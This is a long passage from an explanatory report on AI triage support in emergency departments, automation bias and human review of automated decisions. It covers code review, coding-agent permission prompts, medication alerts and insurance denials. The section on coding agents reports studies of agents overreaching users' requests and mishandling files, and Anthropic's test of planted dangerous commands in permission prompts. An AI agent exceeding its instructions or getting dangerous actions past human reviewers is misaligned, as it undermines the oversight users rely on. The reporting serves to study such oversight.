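At the three departments, the nurse enters the routine triage data as part of her usual computer work, and the proposal appears within seconds with a short explanation in plain language. To produce the explanation, the software calculates how far each input raised or lowered the patient's estimated risk (using a method called Shapley Additive Explanations) and describes the largest contributions. For the woman with the tight chest, it might mention her age, her complaint and her normal vital signs. The explanation can cover only the data the model received, so the nurse will not learn from it that nobody has asked about the past two days.

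Nurses then indicated whether they agreed with the proposal and assigned a level themselves, which could be different. A nurse using the tool properly therefore still meets the patient, asks the questions and takes the vital signs, and if she takes only a quick look, the model has less information. But she sees the software's level before she commits to her own.

The nurse must decide whether to rely on the software or override it, and she remains accountable either way, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a study of nurses' willingness to use such systems. Nurses in China interviewed for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* expected software to relieve them at peak hours, when they have 3 to 5 minutes per patient, but they were vague about what their own responsibility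 would then be. Some who had used such software worried about patients with complicated conditions.

### Three departments before and after

Taylor and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, comparing the 180 days before each department introduced it with the 180 days after. Levin and colleagues give the number of visits at each level, and the first row of the table is calculated from those numbers by subtraction.

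| Level assigned by the nurse | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

Nurses put almost the same number of patients at the two urgent levels as before, but they used level 3 less and levels 4 and 5 much more. An influx of people with minor complaints can't account for all of this, because total visits rose by 7,840 in the second period while visits at levels 4 and 5 rose by 12,366. A tool that moves patients out of level 3 could be useful where that level is used as heavily as it was at Kaiser.

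Moving patients to a less urgent level could also be dangerous if some of them were seriously ill. However, Jikguard reports that nurses with the tool identified a larger share of the patients who later died in the hospital or went to intensive care. If they did so without flagging more patients as urgent, and the patients were similar in the two periods, the nurses got better at distinguishing seriously ill patients from the rest.

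The median stay also fell, from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The sickest patients' wait to move to critical care reportedly fell by more than two hours. Better triage levels could account for part of that drop, but the wait also depends on when a critical care bed is free.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Each period lasted 180 days, about half a year, so the two periods at each department fell in different seasons. The earliest "before" period ran from November 2020 to May 2021, during the covid-19 pandemic, when many people with minor complaints may have stayed away. Their return would have raised both the number of visits and the share at levels 4 and 5, even without the software. The departments started using the software at different times, so these effects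 would have varied between them, but they could still have influenced the results. Taylor and colleagues also didn't follow patients after they left the department, so they can't say whether the software improved anyone's health.

There is also a commercial interest. Levin, who also led early published work on the model in 2018, is at Danaher Diagnostics, and another affiliation on the 2026 paper is Radiometer. Both companies sell medical diagnostics. The paper includes a calculation of the most a hospital could pay, without losing money, for a tool that makes a crowded department 5% more efficient. The result is $66.02 or $4.69 per visit, depending on how costs are counted. A replication by people with no stake in the tool would be valuable, though the commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong. There is little other evidence from practice. A 2025 review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial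 Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, included only six studies, the smallest with 146 patients.

### Language models at triage

Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can read a nurse's notes or a whole conversation instead of a fixed list of inputs. Researchers have mostly tested them on written records, where the answers don't affect anyone's care. In an early test, a model correctly picked the more urgent of two patients in 88% of 500 pairs, compared with 86% for a physician, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024).

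More recent results are mixed. A comparison from February 2026, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, covered about 1,500 children and took the physician's triage level as correct. ChatGPT 4o matched that level for 76.1% of the children, the nurses for 53.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. At the European Emergency Medicine Congress, researchers presented a study in which doctors and nurses did better than ChatGPT overall. *AI Falls Short in Emergency Triage* reports that ChatGPT was more accurate than the nurses on the most critical cases but tended to overtriage. A lower threshold for assigning urgent levels would produce both results, even if ChatGPT were no better at telling critical patients from the rest.

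The two language models were 29 points apart on the same children, so whether "AI" is better than nurses depends on the model, and both of these have since been superseded. It also depends on whose triage level counts as correct. A model may match physicians because it judges urgency well, or because it has learned the same habits from text that physicians wrote.

Some tests resemble real triage more closely. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used the records of 39,375 patients from a Greek university hospital, a far larger and less selective sample than a set of invented cases. In Korea, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, recorded real conversations between triage staff and patients and later gave them to the models. These conversations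 include irrelevant remarks that a nurse would leave out of her notes, but the models still received only the replies to questions a human had chosen to ask.

At a real triage desk, the facts also arrive one at a time. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models using the ESI's rules and a triage conversation that unfolded in steps. The models gave too much weight to the main complaint and too little to what came later. Doctors in the American heart study similarly gave too much weight to chest pain. If the nurse and the software both settle on "tight chest, normal readings" and discount the tiredness, the software gives her no independent check.

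Software of this kind has been used much less with patients. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early trial of Shaked, a system that combines several language models, in a large emergency department. According to a summary of the paper, clinicians integrated Shaked safely into their work but used it steadily less over the four weeks. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that Rambam hospital in Haifa had been using Shaked for six months, and that its developers credit it with cutting an hour from the time needed to admit patients. Shaked suggests diagnoses and treatments, so even a careful trial would not show what a nurse does with a proposed triage level.

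### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when the available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a formal definition that also covers failing to notice problems because the machine did not flag them. A nurse who puts a grey, sweating man at level 3 because the software proposes it makes the first kind of error, which psychologists call an error of commission. If the software raises no alarm about the woman with the tight chest and the nurse therefore never asks about her week, that is an error of omission, which would be much harder to find in the record.

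Researchers can measure the bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case or ignore it. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors and left the other half's unchanged. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies that reviewers score the answers without knowing each doctor's group.

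In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. After adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis. These figures are averages over all six cases, but both groups received the same good advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap in first-choice diagnosis was about 37 points on the three cases with altered advice.

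Automation bias doesn't explain all of that gap, however. Suppose that doctors working alone would get 60% of the altered cases right, that good advice raises this to 90%, and that bad advice lowers it to 53%. Then 30 of the 37 points would be help that the second group never received, and only 7 would be harm. Under other assumptions, harm could account for most of the gap. The trial shows convincingly that the quality of the advice affected trained doctors who were free to ignore it, but because it had no group without advice, it can't show how many correct judgements they abandoned.

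The same researchers ran a second trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who also saw a warning about each recommendation's likely reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. The doctors could therefore catch at least some of the errors when prompted to look.

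Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A triage nurse whose software has been right all week is in a similar position to the radiologists after the first ten mammograms, although she can see and question the patient.

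Explanations may not protect her either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Judging a proposal as well as a patient

When software proposes a triage level, the nurse still has to decide how urgently the patient needs care, but she also has to decide whether the software could be wrong about this patient. To do that, she needs to know what information it used. If she knows that the model never received the woman's tiredness or an ECG, she can treat level 3 as an estimate from incomplete facts and look for the missing ones. She may not look any further if she mistakes the proposal for a second opinion from someone who has seen the patient.

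Knowing when to distrust the software is a skill, and the nurse can learn it only if she finds out when the software was wrong. She will probably hear how the proposals she accepted turned out as rarely as she hears how her own decisions did.

Pressure could make this worse. Accepting a proposal takes a moment, but a nurse who doubts it has to ask more questions while other patients wait. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, many authors fear that clinicians will rely too heavily on software when time is short or the workload is heavy. This has not yet been clearly shown. The trial in Pakistan allowed more than 12 minutes a case, and the evaluation of the three departments did not establish whether nurses accepted more proposals when the waiting room was full.

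### What an agreement rate leaves open

Nurses who behave very differently can agree with the software at the same high rate, so that rate alone is a poor check for automation bias. Suppose the software proposes the right level for 850 of 1,000 patients, and three nurses each accept 900 of the proposals and change the other 100.

| What the nurse does | Wrong proposals corrected (of 150) | Right proposals changed to wrong ones (of 850) | Wrong levels at the end |
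|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the patient first and notices things the software lacks | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Assesses the patient first but tends to miss what the software misses | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Accepts by default and changes some levels to suit the free beds | 15 | 85 | 220 |

All three nurses have an agreement rate of 90%. The second works as conscientiously as the first, but her patients would have done just as well if she had accepted every proposal. To tell the three apart, we would need to know which proposals were right, and that again raises the problem of choosing a reference standard.

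Taylor and colleagues compared the accuracy of nurses who often agreed with the tool, nurses who seldom did, and the tool alone. In the passage that Jikguard quotes, the nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed always did worse. A nurse who accepted every proposal would be exactly as accurate as the tool, so the nurses who did better must have changed some proposals, and their changes must have been improvements on balance. Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who agreed more may simply have been better clinicians who knew when the tool was right, and they don't conclude that agreeing made anyone more accurate.

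In the remaining cases, which were the majority for the first group, the nurse and the tool agreed. In each case, the nurse may have chosen the level herself before seeing the proposal, or she may have copied it from the screen. The only direct evidence would be a level she recorded before the proposal appeared. The Mount Sinai study collected nurses' own predictions, but to compare them with the model's, not to see whether the nurses changed their minds.

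*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) includes the missing step, an unaided first answer, though it studied doctors answering medical questions. Seeing a language model's answer then raised the 46 doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because both answers were recorded, the researchers could separate useful changes of mind from harmful ones. They also examined what happened when the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer.

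| | Without a supporting source | With a supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctors resisted the model's incorrect answer | 92% | 35% |

When the model's answer came with a supporting source, doctors moved towards that answer whether it was right or wrong. Their agreement rate would have risen in both cases, so someone looking only at that rate could not have known that doctors were giving up correct answers when the model was wrong.

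Making clinicians answer first may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which software improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it at the start or as a second opinion. A doctor who has already written down an answer may also defend it, rightly or wrongly. But if the nurse reads "level 3" before recording her own level for the woman with the tight chest, and then agrees, the record won't show whether she would have chosen level 2 on her own.

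## Do people who review many automated decisions make the same shift?

When machines produce decisions faster than people can check them, people check a smaller share closely. Triage nurses describe something similar when the waiting room fills. But reviewers, who must approve, change or reject what a machine has decided or proposed, often do less than judge each case by its familiar type. Some approve without looking, and some decisions reach no human at all. Pressure also seems to affect the two groups in opposite ways. The nurses in Chen's American study rated more patients as urgent when the department was full, while busy reviewers let more decisions through.

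The direct evidence comes from four kinds of review work. Researchers have rarely measured both how long reviewers spend on a decision and how often they get it wrong, so the evidence from each kind is incomplete.

### Code review when output triples

He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI tools to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had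 about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The table converts the published percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the change.

| What happened to the pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

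Reviewers kept doing careful reviews. They commented on more pull requests than before, though the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the additional pull requests were therefore approved without comment or not reviewed by a person at all. Software took over much of the checking, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

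A silent approval may follow careful reading that turned up nothing wrong. The study recorded how long each pull request took to move through the process, but not how long reviewers spent reading it. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than similar ones without the label, and they drew about 9% more human comments, so reviewers weren't simply approving AI-written code without checking it. Late in the period, the company also chose to send some pull requests through automated review and approval, but that choice isn't evidence of how any individual's judgement changed.

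Known errors did not rise suddenly. Reversals of earlier changes made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after their AI-authored work was merged. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

### Permission prompts from coding agents

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, often asking permission before each step. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

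To test reviewers' attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after the tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct measurement of reviewers missing more errors as they make more decisions, but it comes from a company arguing for its own automated alternative. The testers were not working on their own projects, so approving a dangerous command would have done them little harm. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often, in which case part of the fall reflects who was still being tested rather than a change in attention. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell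 whether they became less willing to object or worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. Approving a prompt because it looks familiar is pattern recognition, and this account is the closest match to what triage nurses report.

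Pattern recognition is a poor basis for approval when dangerous and harmless requests look alike. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. The prompt shows the command but not the script's code, which could do anything. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what would happen (some reports involved both).

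Too many prompts can't be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid types of action, and so saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The group with fewer prompts blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

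Based on the published counts, about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in the rules group, which implies about 40% in the group that judged every action. Most people in the rules group had chosen "ask", and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead had the user's explicit approval. Some users may have welcomed the extra help even though it exceeded their request. But neither a long queue nor rare errors can explain why people approved so many overreaching actions.

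### Medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions between drugs and unsuitable doses. The doctor is reviewing an automated warning about her own decision, and the quick response is to override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In one of those studies, emergency doctors overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts and doctors on general wards overrode 57%. Pressure might explain the gap, but so might differences in the patients and drugs.

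Doctors who see more alerts also override a larger share of them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer warnings over three years overrode 70% on average, while the 40 who received more overrode 90.5%. Specialists' greater experience with such patients doesn't seem to explain the higher rate. When researchers checked a sample of 289 overrides, they judged only 29.4% appropriate, and the share was slightly lower among the most frequent overriders.

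Other alerts should be overridden. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 63.4% to 100% of drug-allergy alert overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) at a Korean hospital were clinically relevant. The study covered only 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cautions that when nearly every warning is irrelevant, overriding can become a habit that continues when a warning matters. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

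Doctors may also override an alert because the task can wait. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts* reports that doctors at an English hospital overrode 69% of alerts. During ward rounds, they were less likely to act on a reminder to assess the risk of blood clots, because staff usually did those assessments in the afternoon. Override logs can't show whether a doctor put off the assessment or never read the reminder. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* suggests using eye trackers to find out whether doctors pay attention to alerts.

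### Insurance denials signed in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the PXDX system at the American health insurer Cigna. According to Consumer Action (2023), an algorithm flags claims for tests or treatments that Cigna does not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors sign the denials in batches. Doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

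One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. At 1.2 seconds each, that is 20 hours of work, whereas at five minutes each it would have taken 5,000 hours. Becker's reports in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* that a former Cigna doctor described a faster pace of 50 claims in 10 seconds.

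According to the reporting, the system allowed doctors to deny claims without opening the patient's file, so they were signing off on medical judgements made by the algorithm. Doctors who did this could not have been recognising a familiar type of patient, because they had not looked at the file. Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade earlier, so it was not a response to a sudden rush, and a former official said the company's lawyers had approved it.

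Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. Patients sued in July 2023, alleging that the system wrongfully and automatically denied payments that Cigna owed. One of them, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had been referred for an ultrasound because of suspected ovarian cancer risk, according to Crooks and Liars (2023). These reports date from the start of the lawsuit, so they can't show whether a court has accepted the allegations.

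The share of wrong denials is also unknown. Appeals would reveal some of them, but former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal.

### The easier answer

In all four cases, reviewers drift towards the answer that takes least effort. Approving a command takes one click, while refusing it means working out what is wrong and what to do instead. A code reviewer who objects has to explain why and look at the code again later. Overriding an alert is quicker than finding another drug. At Cigna, denying a claim was quicker because the algorithm had already proposed the denial.

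A triage nurse, by contrast, can write level 2 as quickly as level 3, and the extra work falls on her colleagues. This could explain why nurses under pressure become more cautious while reviewers become more permissive. It also fits Chen's suggestion that busy doctors admit patients because arranging a safe discharge takes more effort. No study has tested this explanation directly by changing how much work each answer requires, but it gives a better prediction than the assumption that hurried people always overlook danger.

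### Do reviewers miss mistakes because mistakes are rare?

Reviewers may also miss wrong decisions because they seldom see one. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, and say whether it is there. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are normally rare in screening work. Among 1,000 women who have a mammogram in North America, three or four are likely to have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

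Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no clear change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The effect was not clearly weaker in professionals than in novices. Time limits also made no clear difference, so people can miss rare targets even when they aren't in a hurry.

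Some of this caution about raising the alarm is reasonable. Suppose a clue is five times as common in wrong decisions as in right ones. If half of all decisions are wrong, a decision with that clue has an 83% chance of being wrong (odds of 5 to 1), which justifies an objection. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 5% (odds of 5 to 99), which perhaps justifies only a second look. When wrong decisions are rare, reviewers also miss fewer of them in total. At the original miss rates, a reviewer of 1,000 decisions would overlook 35 of 500 wrong ones when half are wrong, but only 3 of 10 when 1% are wrong.

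Reviewers won't necessarily show the same effect, because it depends on feedback. It was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they lowered their threshold and counted more borderline items as members of the rare category. Reviewing a decision may be more like sorting than like searching for a letter, and most reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. On this evidence, a reviewer without feedback might raise her threshold only a little, or even become more suspicious.

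However, reviewers may get something that works like feedback. After a user approves a safe command, the agent carries on and nothing bad happens. Fifty such approvals could teach the user to expect the next command to be safe too, which would fit the decline among Anthropic's testers. It would not explain the whole result, since even early in the session they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, compared with 30% in the original search experiment. And in Yan's study, people approved many overreaching actions even though these made up more than a third of the total.

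Boredom is another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. The target appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no target was there, so a manager who measures time per decision could mistake a distracted reviewer for a careful one.

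The low-prevalence effect plausibly contributes to missed mistakes in review work, but this has not been established. A direct test would give similar groups of reviewers the same wrong decisions, mixed in with different numbers of right ones, and the feedback they normally get at work.

### The nurse's desk and the reviewer's screen

How closely reviewing automated decisions resembles triage depends on the kind of review, and the two jobs differ in ways that affect how well a person can judge.

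| | Triage nurse | Reviewer | Reviewer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | sees and questions the patient | often sees a code, a summary or a command | usually worse |
| A recommendation on the screen | only where the department uses triage software | nearly always | worse |
| How often there is something to catch | about 3 critical patients in 100 at Kaiser | varies, and falls as the machine improves | similar at first, then worse |
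| Mistakes with a shared cause | some | many | worse, unless someone looks for patterns |
| Feedback | rare and late | often rare, though records exist | no better today, but easier to improve |
| Power to slow the queue | very little | often some | better in principle |

The difference in access matters most when facts are missing. A reviewer who reads "tight chest, normal readings, level 3" can't learn from the screen that the woman has been tired for two days, but a nurse can ask her. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but has to redo the research to find a relevant case that the software left out. Prompts from coding agents usually show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Code reviewers have better access because they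 can read the whole change and run it.

Access alone doesn't guarantee that people find mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. The doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, so missing facts are not always harder to notice, at least for someone who knows what the message should contain.

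Seeing a recommendation on the screen exposes reviewers to automation bias. Medication alerts are an exception. They appear after the doctor has chosen a drug, so she is more likely to keep her choice than to follow the alert.

A better machine would leave fewer errors in total, but it would also give the reviewer fewer chances to learn what they look like. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. If these never overlap, 1,000 cases would contain about 49 errors, and a reviewer who caught a third would miss about 33. Nurses also look for something rare, but they see seriously ill patients on most shifts.

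Nurses can share a misunderstanding, as when Korean nurses misapplied the pain scale, but an algorithm repeats its mistake far more consistently. If it wrongly treats an ultrasound as unnecessary for a certain diagnosis, it will flag every claim with that combination. This multiplies the harm but also gives reviewers more chances to notice. If 20 reviewers each saw one of these claims and had the same 13.6% chance of objecting as Anthropic's testers, there would be a 95% chance that at least one objected, provided their chances were independent. They often won't be, because a mistake that looks harmless to one reviewer will probably look harmless to the next. And one objection helps the other 19 patients only if somebody traces the mistake back to the rule.

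Feedback varies even more between review jobs than between emergency departments. A developer may find out within seconds that an agent has deleted the wrong file, while an insurance doctor may never hear from a patient who paid the bill. Mistakes can also get past several reviewers in a row. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court case in which neither the lawyer who filed citations to non-existent cases nor the trial judge caught them, and the judge relied on them in an order that a higher court later overturned. Reliable intuition needs quick, clear feedback, so experience alone does not make a reviewer's quick approvals trustworthy.

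The nurse can't stop patients from arriving, and a patient may get worse while waiting. A pull request doesn't change overnight, and a developer can pause an agent, so reviewers should find it easier to take their time. But the people who set their targets may not allow it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, and at least 114 hours at its peak. The company dealt with this by sending a smaller share of pull requests through that kind of review, not by reviewing faster.

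### When fast approval is right

A reviewer who approves almost everything may be using her time well. Checking a decision is worth the effort when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal it, L is the loss if the mistake goes through, and c is the cost of checking, including delay. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a check catches half of the mistakes and each check costs $5, then checking pays only when a mistake would cost more than $1,000. A change to a web page that a colleague can undo in minutes doesn't meet that standard, but a command that could erase a customer database does.

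The value of d is easy to forget. If tired reviewers catch only 5% of mistakes, the loss from a mistake has to exceed $10,000 before the same $5 check is worthwhile. Requiring a person to sign off on every decision may then be an expensive way to prevent very little harm, even when the stakes are fairly high.

Some of the evidence supports fast approval. Many overridden alerts were irrelevant, and reversals did not rise at the software company when human review decreased. Users of Claude Code also seem to save their attention for larger choices, since they reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Triage nurses do the same when they spend one minute on a sprained wrist and six on a tight chest.

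But fast approval is safe only if reviewers still stop for the exceptions or someone can reverse the damage, because a reviewer can be right to approve 97% of prompts and still approve a dangerous one. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was clear from the text, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The calculation also depends on whose loss counts. A company that saves time on a code review has to deal with the extra work itself if it approves a faulty change. When an insurer wrongly denies a claim, the patient bears the loss, while the insurer saves both the doctor's time and the payment. If 5% of the 300,000 denials at Cigna were wrong, 15,000 patients would have faced bills they did not owe. Unless patients appealed, L would be close to zero or negative for the insurer, so an insurer that considered only its own costs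 would have no reason to check.

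## What keeps judgement accurate when the volume cannot be cut?

When patients keep arriving and no extra nurses are available, an emergency department can still change how it does triage. Researchers have tested several changes, but the randomised trials mostly measured how long patients stayed or whether they died, not whether their triage levels were right. The studies that measured accuracy mostly compared nurses before and after a change, without a control group, so something else may have caused any difference.

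### Tests that start from the complaint

Some departments let the triage nurse order tests as soon as a patient reports a particular complaint. A patient with chest pain then gets an ECG whatever triage level the nurse assigns. The nurse still has to hear the complaint, but doesn't have to judge how dangerous it is. At Kaiser, ECGs ordered this way may explain why undertriaged heart attack patients did not clearly wait longer for their tests.

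*Advanced triage protocols in the emergency department* pools randomised trials. In seven of them, with 8,229 patients, the protocols shortened the average stay by a reported 36 minutes, a result the reviewers rate as low certainty. The figure is doubtful because the pooled result is given as −0.36. If that is in hours, the saving was about 22 minutes, and if it is in standard deviations, it doesn't convert directly to minutes. Five trials also compared the tests requested and found no clear difference.

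The pooled results concern speed, not triage accuracy, and a chest-pain protocol does nothing for a patient who mentions only tiredness.

### Vital signs and complaint charts

A rule alone doesn't ensure that nurses take vital signs, even though making them compulsory seems an obvious remedy for quick-look triage. In *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014) studied patients aged 65 and over at the university hospital in Basel, where nurses used the ESI. Of 176 patients at level 3, 88.6% had the relevant vital signs taken at triage, but only 15.9% had a full set. Nurses rarely counted breaths, which took a minute and had to be done manually.

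When nurses did count breaths, the odds that they assigned the correct level were about 4.5 times higher. Fast breathing may have alerted them to danger, or the nurses who took the time to count may have been more careful generally. But counting takes a minute, and in the earlier queueing example, going from four minutes to five per patient tripled the average wait.

*Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* reports that adding normal and abnormal values for vital signs to every flowchart in a new version of the Manchester system did not improve triage of children, though the researchers had expected it to. They cite earlier studies in which knowing the vital signs affected the triage decision for 6% to 8% of patients, but none of those studies checked whether the changes were correct.

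In a cohort of about 6,300 adults, *Abnormal vital signs are strong predictors for intensive care unit admission* found that vital signs were the strongest predictor of death in hospital, and that the patient's complaint did not clearly improve the prediction once the analysis included them. Yet the complaint alone determined the final triage level for 52.3% of patients, and vital signs alone for 6%. The complaint still matters in triage, because a man with a kidney stone is unlikely to die but should not wait.

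*The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* reports a trial of triage without complaint charts. After taking vital signs, nurses were formally allowed to use their judgement to raise the triage level by up to two steps or lower it by one. Across 45,347 visits to two hospitals, 3.42% of patients died within 30 days under the new method and 3.43% under the traditional scale. The confidence interval includes differences of up to about a third of a percentage point in either direction, or a tenth of the death rate.

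Under the new method, nurses put 16.4% of patients in the second most urgent category, compared with 29.0% under the traditional scale. There was no measurable increase in deaths, but waiting times did not improve.

### Patients who are already waiting

A correct triage level can become wrong while the patient waits. Some Danish departments re-evaluate waiting patients on a schedule. *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?* describes a schedule in which staff re-evaluate non-urgent patients every 180 minutes and those with minor complaints every 240.

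Washington (2004), in *Triage Time Bomb*, recommends periodic reassessment for everyone in the waiting room but gives no figures on its effect. If 30 people are waiting and each check takes two minutes, checking everyone once an hour would take all of one nurse's time.

Reassessment also helps only if somebody acts on it. In the case Washington discusses, a triage nurse asked a doctor about a child with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. The doctor told her to bring the child in at once, but the charge nurse, who was managing the department, said there were not enough staff. The parent left for another hospital, where the child arrived in cardiac arrest. Washington argues that the charge nurse should have let the child in, because staff can monitor an unstable patient better in a treatment area, even an overcrowded one, than in a waiting room.

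### A doctor at triage

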